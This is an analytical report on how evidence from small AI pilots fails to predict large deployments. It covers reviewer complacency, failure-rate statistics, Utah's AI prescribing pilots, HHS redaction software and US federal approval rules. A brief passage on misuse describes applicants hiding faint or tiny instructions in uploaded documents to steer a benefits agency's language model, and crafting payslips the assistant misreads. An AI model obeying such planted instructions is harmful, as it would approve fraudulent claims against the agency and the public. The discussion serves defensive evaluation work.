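A successful pilot can make staff worse at checking the system's output. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The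 researchers had invented the suggestions, and few hospitals would keep a product with so many errors, so these figures do not predict error rates in practice. But a pilot on easy cases can build trust in the same way, and staff may then carry that trust over to harder cases.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, directly varied how much AI reviewers trusted the AI model whose work they checked. The reviewers checked briefs containing nine figures from company filings. When Lijo told a reviewer that the drafter made a tenth as many errors as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true error rate. A manager who only timed the work would have seen it get faster, but not the missed errors. People may respond less sharply than these AI reviewers did.

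Some errors escape even attentive people. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), almost nobody caught errors that required checking a claim against its evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 36 people supervising an AI that wrote code. They were confident but missed hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a specific fault. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted medical records, describes a similar difficulty with clinical notes, where a clinician has to realise that something is missing from the draft.

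The agency can measure all this before it expands by giving ordinary caseworkers the planned daily workload for a week, planting known errors in some drafts, and counting how many they catch. Caseworkers at Northfield caught 95% of the wrong drafts. If the agency processes 50,000 claims and 4% of drafts are still wrong, that catch rate would result in 100 wrong decisions. If busier caseworkers catch only 70%, there would be 600. That is 300 times as many wrong decisions as in the pilot, from 50 times as many claims.

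Better tools can recover some of the lost time. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that checks each legal requirement and links its answer to the relevant passage in the file. In a trial with 66 law students, those who used it were 6% more accurate and 26% faster. The students had more time than court staff do, so the court would still need to test the assistant at four minutes a case.

An organisation should also decide what happens after a reviewer handles an alert. In the food-benefit simulation, cases the AI flagged received no further ordinary review, so any error the reviewer failed to correct became final. Cases it did not flag could still go through ordinary review, so a scheme that combined AI and ordinary review was more vulnerable to poor corrections than to missed flags. Rechecking a random sample of finished alerts would show how often corrections fail.

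### A larger reward for misuse

A pilot with no fraud is weak evidence that a large deployment will have none, because people put more effort into beating a system when success pays more. Suppose it takes £20,000 worth of work to design a fake payslip that the assistant reliably misreads, and each successful claim brings in £2,000, so a fraudster needs ten successes to break even. In a one-office pilot, where a senior reviewer reopens every file, somebody would probably notice the pattern before the tenth. Among 50,000 claims, ten are easy to miss, and the fraudster can also sell the method to others.

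Payslips are only one target, since an applicant can also target the language model by hiding instructions in an uploaded document, in text too small or faint for a caseworker to see. Expanding access from 12 employees to 300 also creates far more accounts that someone could steal and raises the chance that a caseworker will look up a neighbour's income.

The agency cannot calculate a future fraud rate from the pilot, but it can estimate the cost of an attack. It can hire a few testers, give them the information any applicant could get, and record how long they take to find a method that works. It should then compare that cost with what the method could earn across the whole service before anyone noticed. If the method would be profitable, the agency should assume somebody will find it. Faster detection reduces the reward even if the flaw remains.

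### Changes in applicants and records

Honest people adapt as well. If a phrase in an application often leads to a warning, advice charities will learn to avoid it and pass on better wording. That may help people who owe nothing, but the phrase will no longer distinguish risky claims from safe ones. A three-month pilot in one office will usually end before this happens.

The workload can also grow as use of a tool expands. Worledge and colleagues warn that debt buyers may use AI to file more cases in Los Angeles, where the number of collection cases is already rising. If a tool cuts the review time per case by 26%, a rise of about 35% in filings would use up all the time saved. Before promising savings, an agency should ask whether AI will also help people file more cases.

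A system's mistakes can later become its inputs. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The remaining errors enter the patient's record, where the next doctor or AI system may read them as facts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* calls the reuse of faulty information "contamination" and suggests measuring how often a system keeps, uses and retracts such information.

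The benefits agency could do this by labelling text the assistant wrote and following a sample of known errors through later letters and renewals. It should also keep processing a small, random share of claims without the assistant. Otherwise, after a few years, most of the records for testing a new version will contain the old version's work, and the new version may score well by repeating the same mistakes. The unassisted claims would also show whether applicants' behaviour had changed for other reasons.

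### Supplier updates

A short pilot may run on one model, but a system used for years will probably run on several. The agency can estimate how an update's unfamiliar mistakes would affect claimants. At Northfield, 40 drafts in 1,000 were wrong, and two wrong decisions reached claimants. Suppose a new model gets only 30 drafts in 1,000 wrong, but 20 of those contain new kinds of mistake. If caseworkers catch 95% of the familiar mistakes and half of the new ones, about ten wrong decisions reach claimants instead of two.

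In Lijo's mathematical model, accuracy gains may not reduce escaped errors even after staff have adapted. His imaginary worker keeps checking only while the expected benefit is worth more than the time it takes. In his example, an error takes five minutes on average to find and ten to repair, while an escaped error is as bad as losing 600 minutes. Checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. Above that level, the worker lets errors through at the same 0.85% rate whether 20% or 2% of drafts are wrong, because the worker checks less when the AI model is better. Real workers don't calculate this perfectly, but the result is a good reason not to assume that an upgrade will mean fewer mistakes for the public.

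Two AI systems with similar accuracy can require very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability target.

To estimate the effect of an update, the agency can keep several hundred past claims with agreed answers and run the old and new models on all of them. The list of claims that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong matters more than the total score. Caseworkers can practise on those mistakes before the new model goes live. If the supplier does not announce updates, the agency has to repeat the test on a schedule, and it should replace some of the claims each time so that the set reflects current applicants.

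### Lessons from social programmes

Economists have studied this problem for longer than AI researchers have, because many social programmes work in a trial and then disappoint. In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) directly compared a programme run by a charity with the same programme run by the government. They randomly divided 192 Kenyan state primary schools into three equal groups. Each school in one group got an extra teacher on a fixed-term contract through the charity World Vision, each school in another got one on the same terms through the Ministry of Education, and the third group got none.

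After 17 months, test scores in the charity's schools had improved by about 0.18 standard deviations compared with the schools that got no teacher. In the ministry's schools, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Measured differences between the teachers explained little of the gap. The ministry's teachers waited longer for their pay, and schools with longer delays made less progress.

Politics probably mattered too. In October 2010, four months after the trial began, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country. The prospect of so many contract teachers led the teachers' union to demand permanent jobs and union wages for them, a reaction that a small trial on its own would not have provoked. Bold and colleagues found signs that this weakened teachers' belief that their jobs depended on performance, but only in schools where the ministry ran the programme. The government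 made the 18,000 teachers permanent in September 2011, a month before the researchers ran their final tests.

The ministry could sometimes run the programme well. Its schools did best with higher pay, central hiring, and training for the parents and staff who supervised the teacher. Only four schools were assigned that combination, however, and the national programme left out the training.

A company or agency piloting AI could copy this design. The enthusiastic project team, often with the supplier's engineers on call, would take World Vision's role, and the ordinary IT department would take the ministry's. The organisation would randomly assign half the pilot offices to be supported by the project team and the other half by the IT department. The difference in results is a direct estimate of what the organisation will lose when the IT department takes over.

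The first places to adopt a programme can also be unusually favourable. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) examined 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million US households. In these trials, the company Opower sent people letters comparing their electricity use with their neighbours' and giving tips on saving energy. The letters cut electricity use by about 1.7% at the first ten sites. Allcott used detailed data on those households to predict the results at the next 101 sites, adjusting for differences such as electric heating. The actual average saving at the later sites was 1.26%, which his two methods overestimated by 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points. In a national programme, that overestimate would have been worth $560 million to $920 million in the first year.

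The early power companies served richer and more environmentally minded areas, where people responded more strongly. Many companies also started with heavy users, who had more to save, and each further group of customers at the same company saved about 0.09 points less on average. Allcott does not criticise these decisions, which were reasonable for the businesses, but they mean that results from ten successful sites can all be misleading in the same direction. An organisation can reduce the problem by choosing offices for the next stage at random from the full list instead of asking for volunteers.

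*The Science of Using Science* (Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind, 2019) groups the reasons effects shrink at scale under statistical inference, population and situation. The statistical cause is easy to overlook. Suppose a company runs ten pilots that each truly save ten minutes a task, and measurement error has a standard deviation of five minutes. On average, the best-looking pilot will appear to save almost 18 minutes. If the company expands that pilot, the true saving will still be ten minutes, even if nothing else changes, so the company should repeat the pilot before using its result in a budget.

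Al-Ubaydli and colleagues also point to California, which cut school class sizes after a successful trial in Tennessee. California had to hire so many teachers that more of them lacked experience and full certification, and the benefits were smaller than in the trial. In a later Tennessee programme, average class size fell only from 26 to 25, so most pupils never received what the trial had tested.

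Unlike teaching, software can be copied without losing quality, so California's problem affects only the trainers, reviewers and support staff around it. Allcott's problem applies almost unchanged, since keen offices volunteer for AI pilots just as keen power companies signed up with Opower. The statistical problem is exactly the same. Identical copies also carry a risk that teachers don't, because a faulty update reaches every office on the same day.

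### What can improve with size

Growth also has benefits, including more chances to detect rare faults. A fault that affects one claim in 10,000 has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a pilot of 1,000 claims, but it will appear about five times a year in a service that handles 50,000. With 7,500 self-employed claimants a year instead of ten, the agency can measure how well the assistant serves them. Engineers can correct a fault everywhere at once.

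Support can get better and cheaper as a deployment grows. A supplier that ignores a trial customer may assign a permanent engineer to a national one, and the agency can afford its own testing staff. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues cite a school behaviour programme whose cost per school fell as states built up their own trainers and evaluators.

These gains depend on somebody collecting the information. If five offices each see a rare fault once, each may treat it as a clerical slip, and nobody will connect the cases unless all five report errors to the same place. The agency also needs money to reopen decisions it made before it found the fault, because correcting the software will not repay a claimant who was refused benefits six months earlier.

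## How much evidence the larger deployment needs

A system that sometimes fails can still complete a pilot without a failure, so whoever approves the expansion needs to know how high the failure rate could plausibly be. A short calculation gives an upper limit, provided that staff would have noticed any failures and that the pilot's cases resemble those in the larger deployment.

### The rule of three

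Suppose a system fails in a share p of cases. The chance that one case goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent cases all go well is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean pilot leaves plausible, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. If no failure occurs in n independent cases, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Here, 95% confidence means that a system with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of completing all n cases without a failure.

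If the pilot had one failure, the calculation has to add the chance of exactly one failure to the chance of none. With λ standing for n × p, the equation is approximately e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.05, which gives a λ of about 4.7. For two failures, it is e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2) = 0.05, and λ is about 6.3.

| Failures in the pilot | Upper limit on the rate | Limit after 1,000 cases | Failures this allows in 10 million uses |
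|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/n | 0.30% | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 0.47% | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 0.63% | 63,000 |

A thousand clean cases are therefore compatible with as many as 30,000 failures in 10 million uses. This is an upper limit, and the true number may be zero. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases with no failures, or about 47,000 with one. In general, an organisation that expects N further cases and will accept at most F failures among them needs about 3N/F clean cases.

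Two wrong decisions in 1,000 cases scale up to 100 in 50,000, but the imaginary benefits agency could plausibly see about 315. Its budget for corrections and appeals should cover the higher figure.

The rule assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose the 1,000 claims contain payslips from only 50 payroll programs, and whether the assistant misreads a payslip depends on its layout. The pilot has then tested only 50 layouts, so the share of layouts the assistant misreads could be as high as 6%.

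The cases must also be representative of the larger deployment. A record without failures among single adults, however long, doesn't show how often the system might fail with families. A different base rate also changes the result. After a model update, the agency should restart the count unless it can show that the update could not have affected the kind of failure it is counting.

Finally, the limit of 3/n assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they notice only a share d of failures, the limit rises to 3/(d × n). For example, if reviewers spot half of all failures, 1,000 apparently clean cases put the limit on the failure rate at 0.6% instead of 0.3%. If nobody would have noticed a failure, d is zero and the pilot sets no limit.

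### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah lets companies try AI services that state law would otherwise forbid or leave in doubt, under temporary agreements with its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Two of these agreements cover prescriptions. Nolla Health's AI issues new acne prescriptions, and Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written.

Nolla's pilot loosens supervision as the number of patients grows. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. If the reviews find no bad prescriptions, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate of bad prescriptions at 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. The chance of finding no bad prescriptions by each point shows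 what kind of fault the reviews would reveal.

| True rate of bad prescriptions | Chance of none in 100 patients | Chance of none in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Under 0.01% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% |

A pilot with 100 patients is enough to expose a plainly bad system, but it is a poor test of one that gets 1 in 100 cases wrong. Even a pilot with 500 patients will probably miss a fault that affects 1 in 1,000. If the service later reached 100,000 patients, that fault would affect about 100 of them.

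For many medicines that would rule out loosening supervision so early, but Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. The list excludes isotretinoin, an acne drug taken by mouth that can cause severe birth defects. A wrong choice from the list is more likely to cause irritated skin or a few more weeks of acne. The list limits the damage an error can do, which no number of clean cases could achieve, though it doesn't reduce the error rate. Because the list is short, 100 patients also provide a reasonable number of examples of each treatment.

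The protection lasts only while the list stays the same. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lets Nolla provide only the services in its proposal, and every party must sign any amendment. If Nolla asks to add a riskier drug, the clean record with creams will be little evidence that the AI can prescribe that drug safely.

Doctronic's list is much longer, with 191 drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires a physician's involvement for the first 250 patients. No failures among them would put the overall failure rate below 1.2%, but they would average little more than one patient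 per drug, so a fault that affected only one of the rarer drugs could easily go unnoticed. Fortune (2026) reported a requirement of 250 reviews for each category of medicine, which would be far better evidence.

Accounts of the next phase also differ. Doctronic will check 10% of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare, while Stanford University's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a retrospective review of the next 1,000 patients. If doctors review all 1,000 cases and find no problems, the limit is 0.3%. If they review only 100 and find none, the limit is 3%, no better than in Nolla's first stage.

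Doctronic's application also cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its AI and the clinician agreed on the treatment plan in 99.2% of cases. Four disagreements in 500 are compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 1.8%. The bigger problem is that diagnosing a new complaint by video is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood-pressure drug.

The state has published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving the other 9%. They thought that 31% of the referred cases did not need a doctor, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy welcomed that caution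 in a new system.

A second doctor then reviewed the requests for more information and usually disagreed with them, which raised the share of renewals approved by at least one doctor to 97%. This figure overstates agreement because only the cases that went against the AI got a second review. Doctors evidently differ about renewals, so a second doctor would probably have questioned some of those the first approved. To measure agreement fairly, the second doctor should review a random sample of all the recommendations without seeing the first doctor's answer. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review.

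Even 97% leaves 3% of recommended renewals that neither doctor approved based on the information the AI had gathered. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If it contained 200 recommended renewals, six would have failed this test, and the true rate could be nearly 6%. Many of those renewals would have been harmless, so that figure is an upper limit on questionable decisions, not injuries.

The evidence on injuries is reassuring but thin. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that about three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, and that disagreements between doctors and the AI posed at most a minor-to-moderate risk. But a doctor had to authorise every renewal, so this record reflects the AI and the doctor together. A harmful drug interaction may also take months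 to appear, and the patient may go to a hospital where the staff have never heard of Doctronic.

In April the state's Medical Licensing Board asked for the pilot to be suspended, arguing that renewals require clinical judgement about side effects, doses and new interactions. Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician reviews every renewal in the first phase. That answers the board's objection for now, but it won't once doctors review only a sample. The state was right not to hurry the pilot, which was still in its first phase seven months after launch.

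Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals, and it hopes to add injectable drugs later. Tuning might help patients, since nearly a third of referrals were unnecessary. But the AI would then approve cases that it now sends to a doctor, and the existing results include no such approvals. The company should therefore count clean cases only from the date of the change.

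### Names missed in government records

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is piloting AI that blacks out private information before the department releases records under the Freedom of Information Act. A missed name can do lasting harm, because nobody can reliably withdraw a document once people have downloaded it. The department also plans to release more records without waiting for a request. On 24 November 2026, it launched a website with tens of thousands of these records (HHS, 2026).

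HHS's *SI FOIA Pilot Overview* reports that the software processed 13,089 pages in about eight hours and made 148,813 redactions. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI.) Staff found no missed names, personal addresses or identifying numbers in the pages they reviewed by hand, but HHS does not say how many pages they reviewed.

Without that number, no limit follows, because the rule of three has nothing to put in place of n.

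| Pages checked, all clean | Upper limit on pages with a missed name | Possible pages among the 13,089 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | About 3,400 |
| 100 | 3% | About 390 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 39 |
| All 13,089 | None missed, if the checkers were perfect | 0 |

(The table uses the exact equation because 3/n is too rough for ten pages.) The same sentence in the overview would be true in every row.

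HHS also says that human analysts review and approve everything the software suggests. That doesn't mean they check every page for names the software missed. An analyst who goes from one proposed redaction to the next can approve all of them correctly without reading the line that contains a missed name. Even this limited review would take more than 200 hours for 148,813 redactions, at five seconds each.

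The department also claims that records submitted for review have had an error rate below 5%. It does not say whether the rate is a share of pages or of redactions, or whether it counts missed names together with words that the software blacked out unnecessarily. Five per cent of the redactions would be more than 7,000 errors. If those were all unnecessary redactions, the public would lose information it was entitled to, but nobody's address would be exposed.

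HHS could settle most of this cheaply by drawing 3,000 pages at random and asking people who cannot see the software's work to mark every name and number that should be removed. If the software had missed none, the upper limit on its miss rate would be 1 page in 1,000. The sample should cover as many documents and formats as possible, because the 13,089 pages came from only 1,102 documents, and pages from the same document tend to contain the same names in the same places. Even with that result, a larger programme that releases a million pages could release up to 1,000 with a missed name or number. HHS might accept that for routine correspondence but not for medical files or whistleblower complaints.

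### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Counting the cases that passed treats them all alike, although some came much closer to failure than others. Evaluators can measure this for language models, which usually choose their words partly at random and so can answer the same question differently each time. A pilot normally records one answer to each question, but running the question a thousand times may show that the answer is wrong in 1% of runs.

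*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used this to predict failures in deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test. It defines a question's "elicitation probability" as the share of runs in which the question produces the unwanted behaviour. This probability is close to zero for most questions, so the danger comes from the few where it is highest. A larger deployment will include questions with higher probabilities than any in a small test.

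Jones and colleagues first estimate the elicitation probability p of every question in the test and convert it into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. They keep the ten highest scores and pair each with the logarithm of the share of questions that scored at least as high, such as 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. Extreme-value theory, which engineers use to estimate the size of rare floods, suggests that these points should lie close to a straight line. The researchers fit the line, extend it to the size of the planned deployment, and convert the score at that point back into a probability.

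Suppose the benefits agency runs 1,000 old claims through its assistant, many times each, and looks for drafts that wrongly refuse a benefit. The tenth-worst claim produces one in 1% of runs and the worst in 5%. In a normal pilot, with one draft per claim, these ten claims would probably all have come out right. Drawing the line through just those two points gives:

| Number of claims | −ln p for the worst claim | Chance that a draft of that claim is wrong |
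|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.61 | 1% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 3.00 | 5% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1.95 | 14% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.27 | 28% (forecast) |

Each time the number of claims grows tenfold, −ln p is multiplied by the same factor, here about 0.65. The agency should expect some claims that the assistant gets wrong more than a quarter of the time, although it has not yet seen one. It can also look at what the ten worst claims have in common and fix that before expanding.

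Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on Claude models, mainly by measuring how likely the models were to give instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used at most 1,000 questions to forecast the worst of up to 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. Some misses were very large, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts underestimated the danger 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, underestimated it 72% of the time.

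Forecasts of how many questions would be bad were better, typically within a factor of six or seven. The simpler method was wrong by a factor of at least 2,000 on average. Forecasts of the chance that any answer would go wrong were typically off by a factor of 20. That chance can be high even when no single question is dangerous. If each of 100,000 questions has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

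Even with errors this large, the forecasts can distinguish a failure that will happen once a week from one that will happen once a century. But they assume that the deployment receives the same kinds of questions as the test, and the experiments did not cover new groups of users or attackers who learn from each attempt. The method therefore helps when the number of cases grows, but not when the scope changes. It also measures only the software, so the agency would still need to know how many of the bad drafts its caseworkers would catch.

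### Confidence from past safe operation

The rule of three leaves out everything the organisation knew before the pilot. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021) examine how far prior evidence combined with a clean record can justify continuing. Their motivating case is self-driving vehicles, whose developers start with limited operation and extend it if nothing goes wrong. They show mathematically that this approach can be sound under certain conditions, and how much confidence it justifies.

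In a simple version of the argument, engineers are 90% sure before the pilot that the system cannot fail in a particular way. Nothing is known about the other 10%, so the calculation assumes whatever failure rate would make the future look worst. That rate can't be very high, because the pilot would have revealed it, and a very low rate would do little harm in the next stage. After n clean cases, the chance of getting through more of them without a failure is at least:

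| Further cases | With 90% prior confidence | If every failure rate had seemed equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Another n | 97.4% | 50% |
| 10 × n | 92.7% | 9% |
| 100 × n | 90.5% | 1% |

(The last column gives the chance itself, not a minimum.) A clean pilot adds a lot of confidence about a deployment of similar size but almost none about one a hundred times larger, where the agency's confidence stays close to the 90% it started with. This favours expanding in steps, so that each clean stage adds confidence about the next.

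The argument depends on where the 90% comes from. For Nolla's AI, engineers might inspect the code that blocks any drug not on the list, try to defeat it, and reasonably be 90% sure that it cannot fail. Nobody could honestly say that a language model will never write a misleading letter. If the 90% only reflects the sponsor's enthusiasm, the calculation will produce a higher number without adding any evidence. The argument also assumes that the system and the conditions stay the same from one stage to the next.

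### Miles driven and deaths avoided

Self-driving cars are the best-known case in which counting deaths to show safety seemed hopeless. Kalra and Paddock (2016) started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. A single death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

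Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone before selling them. Their arithmetic is still right, but fleets have grown, and 2,500 cars driving at the same pace would cover 275 million miles in six months.

Researchers have also measured safety using harms more common than deaths. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for the robotaxi company Waymo, compared its crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse were 85% less frequent. Injuries are common enough to compare over that distance, while human drivers would have caused only about 0.6 deaths at the national average. An absence of deaths would therefore have been almost no evidence that Waymo's cars were safer.

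This is strong evidence that the cars injure fewer people on the roads where they drive. It is evidence of a lower death rate only if deaths and serious injuries have similar causes, which is likely but not certain. It does not cover snow or rural highways if the cars did not drive there. The company gathered most of the evidence by carrying passengers after regulators had let it operate, whereas Kalra and Paddock were asking what could justify that permission.

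An agency worried about a rare, serious failure can do something similar. Wrongful evictions may be too rare to count in a pilot, but the agency can count wrong rent calculations, which are more common and can lead to them. It should first check past cases to see whether the two are connected before using calculation errors as a measure of wrongful evictions.

### Looking more than once

The limits in the rule of three apply only when an organisation checks the results once, at a point fixed in advance. Organisations usually check every month and expand when the figures are good enough, which gives a bad system several chances to pass.

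Suppose the benefits agency wants to show that fewer than 1 draft in 1,000 contains a serious error. It plans to approve the expansion after 3,000 drafts with no errors. An error turns up, so it extends the test to about 4,700 drafts, where the limit is one error. After another error, it extends the test to 6,300, where the limit is two. Each limit is correct on its own, but an assistant whose true error rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing at the first check, 7.6% by the second and 9.4% by the third, and the chance keeps rising if the agency continues.

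Restarting the count after every failure is worse, because it gives a system that hasn't improved repeated chances to pass. If the supplier's adjustments after each failure achieve nothing and the true failure rate is 1%, each attempt has about a 5% chance of producing 300 clean cases in a row. Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one such run is nearly 40%. A real repair does justify a new count, but the agency should test the repair separately, on the case that failed and others like it.

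The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of planned looks. With three looks, each gets 1.67%, and the limit after a clean record becomes 4.1/n instead of 3/n. The agency would need about 4,100 clean drafts at its first look instead of 3,000. With twelve monthly looks, the limit is about 5.5/n. This correction is somewhat stricter than necessary, and more efficient ones exist, including some that allow a look after every case. All of these corrections require extra cases, and the agency has to choose one before it sees the results.

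Checking for harm every day is still worthwhile, because stopping early when something has gone wrong requires much less evidence than expanding early when no problems have appeared.

### Matching the evidence to the harm

The number of clean cases needed depends on how many failures the organisation could accept, which is a judgement about harm and can't be calculated from a formula. The table below is the author's illustration, not a published standard. It applies 3N/F to expansions of two sizes, and assumes that representative cases are checked only once, that the checkers find no failures, and that they would have noticed any that occurred.

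| Harm from one failure | Example | 10,000 further cases | 1 million further cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor and quickly corrected | A letter gives the wrong opening hours | 300 clean cases, to allow at most 100 failures | 3,000 clean cases, to allow at most 1,000 failures |
| Serious but repairable | The agency wrongly refuses a benefit and later pays it | 3,000 clean cases, to allow at most 10 failures, with checkers who cannot see the system's answer | 30,000 clean cases, to allow at most 100 failures, including cases from the new offices |
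| Severe or irreversible | A drug causes lasting injury, or a released file names an informant | 30,000 clean cases, to allow at most 1 failure; otherwise a person keeps approving every case | 300,000 clean cases, to allow at most 10 failures; few pilots can supply them, so also a tested technical limit on the worst outcome, forecasts of rare failures, and human approval of every case until the evidence exists |

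## When government rules require a new approval

Government rules on new approvals depend mostly on what the system is for and whether the agency still calls the project a pilot. Few mention how many cases an agency has tested, so a public agency may be free to expand with almost no evidence, or may need permission even after 30,000 cases without a problem.

For US federal agencies, the main rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), an OMB memorandum known as M-25-21. OMB does not appear to have amended it. In December 2025, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) still referred agencies to M-25-21's requirements. In March 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the US tax agency, treated M-25-21's deadlines as current.

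### Systems that the rules cover

An agency first has to determine whether its system counts as AI. M-25-21 excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so a US system like Robodebt would fall outside it, however many people it affected. M-25-21 also excludes national security systems.

The agency then has to decide whether the use is "high-impact", meaning that the system's output serves as a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services. A use can still be high-impact if a person checks the output. OMB lists 15 groups of uses that it presumes are high-impact, including decisions on applications for federal benefits and the allocation of care in public health insurance. An official who thinks a use on the list is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's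 chief AI officer, who can reverse that conclusion at any time.

The phrase "principal basis" is open to wide interpretation. OMB's list includes screening people for federal jobs. But in August 2026 the federal personnel office advised that AI used to help evaluate applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). The two positions are compatible as long as a person really evaluates each applicant.

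An AI use can become high-impact as the number of cases grows, even if the software stays the same. If 40 people apply for a job, a recruiter can read every application and treat the AI's ranking as a second opinion. If 4,000 apply and the recruiter reads only the top 50, the ranking alone determines the outcome for the other 3,950. An agency should reconsider whether a use is high-impact whenever the number of cases rises sharply, although M-25-21 sets no number at which it must.

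### The pilot exemption

Agencies must normally apply minimum safeguards to high-impact AI. OMB exempts a pilot that meets four conditions. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration. The chief AI officer must certify that the pilot may go ahead, and the agency must keep a central record of the certification. When possible, people who may interact with the AI must be able to opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed choice. The agency must still apply the minimum safeguards where practicable.

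M-25-21 does not define "limited" or "pilot", or set a maximum number of users, cases or months. One agency could apply the exemption to 12 caseworkers for three months, and another to a whole state for two years. An auditor could not prove from the text alone that the second agency was wrong. But the auditor can ask for the certification and check it for a maximum number of cases and an end date. If it contains neither, the agency has no agreed point at which the exemption ends.

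The right to opt out is also weaker than it sounds. At Northfield, the office in the imaginary benefits agency's pilot, claimants never use the assistant, so an agency could argue that only caseworkers "interact" with it and therefore not let claimants opt out. In other uses, such as Mobile Fortify's face scans on the street, opting out is hardly possible.

An agency that wants to omit a safeguard from a system in full use needs a waiver, which takes considerably more work than certifying a pilot.

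| | Pilot certification | Waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | The programme is limited in scale and duration | A written risk assessment finds that the safeguard would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations |
| Renewal | None required | Certified again every year |
| Review after a significant change | None required | Required |
| Report to OMB | None required | Within 30 days |
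| Public summary | None required | Required |

There is a reasonable case for this difference, because a small trial can do only limited harm and the agency may need its results to write a good impact assessment. But that case weakens as the pilot grows, and an official who doesn't want to write the assessment has a reason to keep calling the project a pilot. OMB could remove most of that incentive by making each certification expire after a fixed number of months or cases.

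### Duties after the exemption ends

Once a high-impact use no longer qualifies as a pilot, the agency must apply the minimum safeguards, obtain a waiver or safely stop using the AI. Under the safeguards, it must test the system and write an impact assessment before deployment, then monitor the system in use. It must also train operators, provide human oversight, give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate, and collect feedback from users and the public.

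The testing must reflect "expected real-world outcomes". OMB sets no sample size or pass mark and does not forbid agencies from reusing a pilot's results. Elsewhere in M-25-21, OMB tells agencies to reuse assessments of AI performance and to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks. That is sensible for a second office that handles the same claims in the same way, but harder to defend for an office with different claims.

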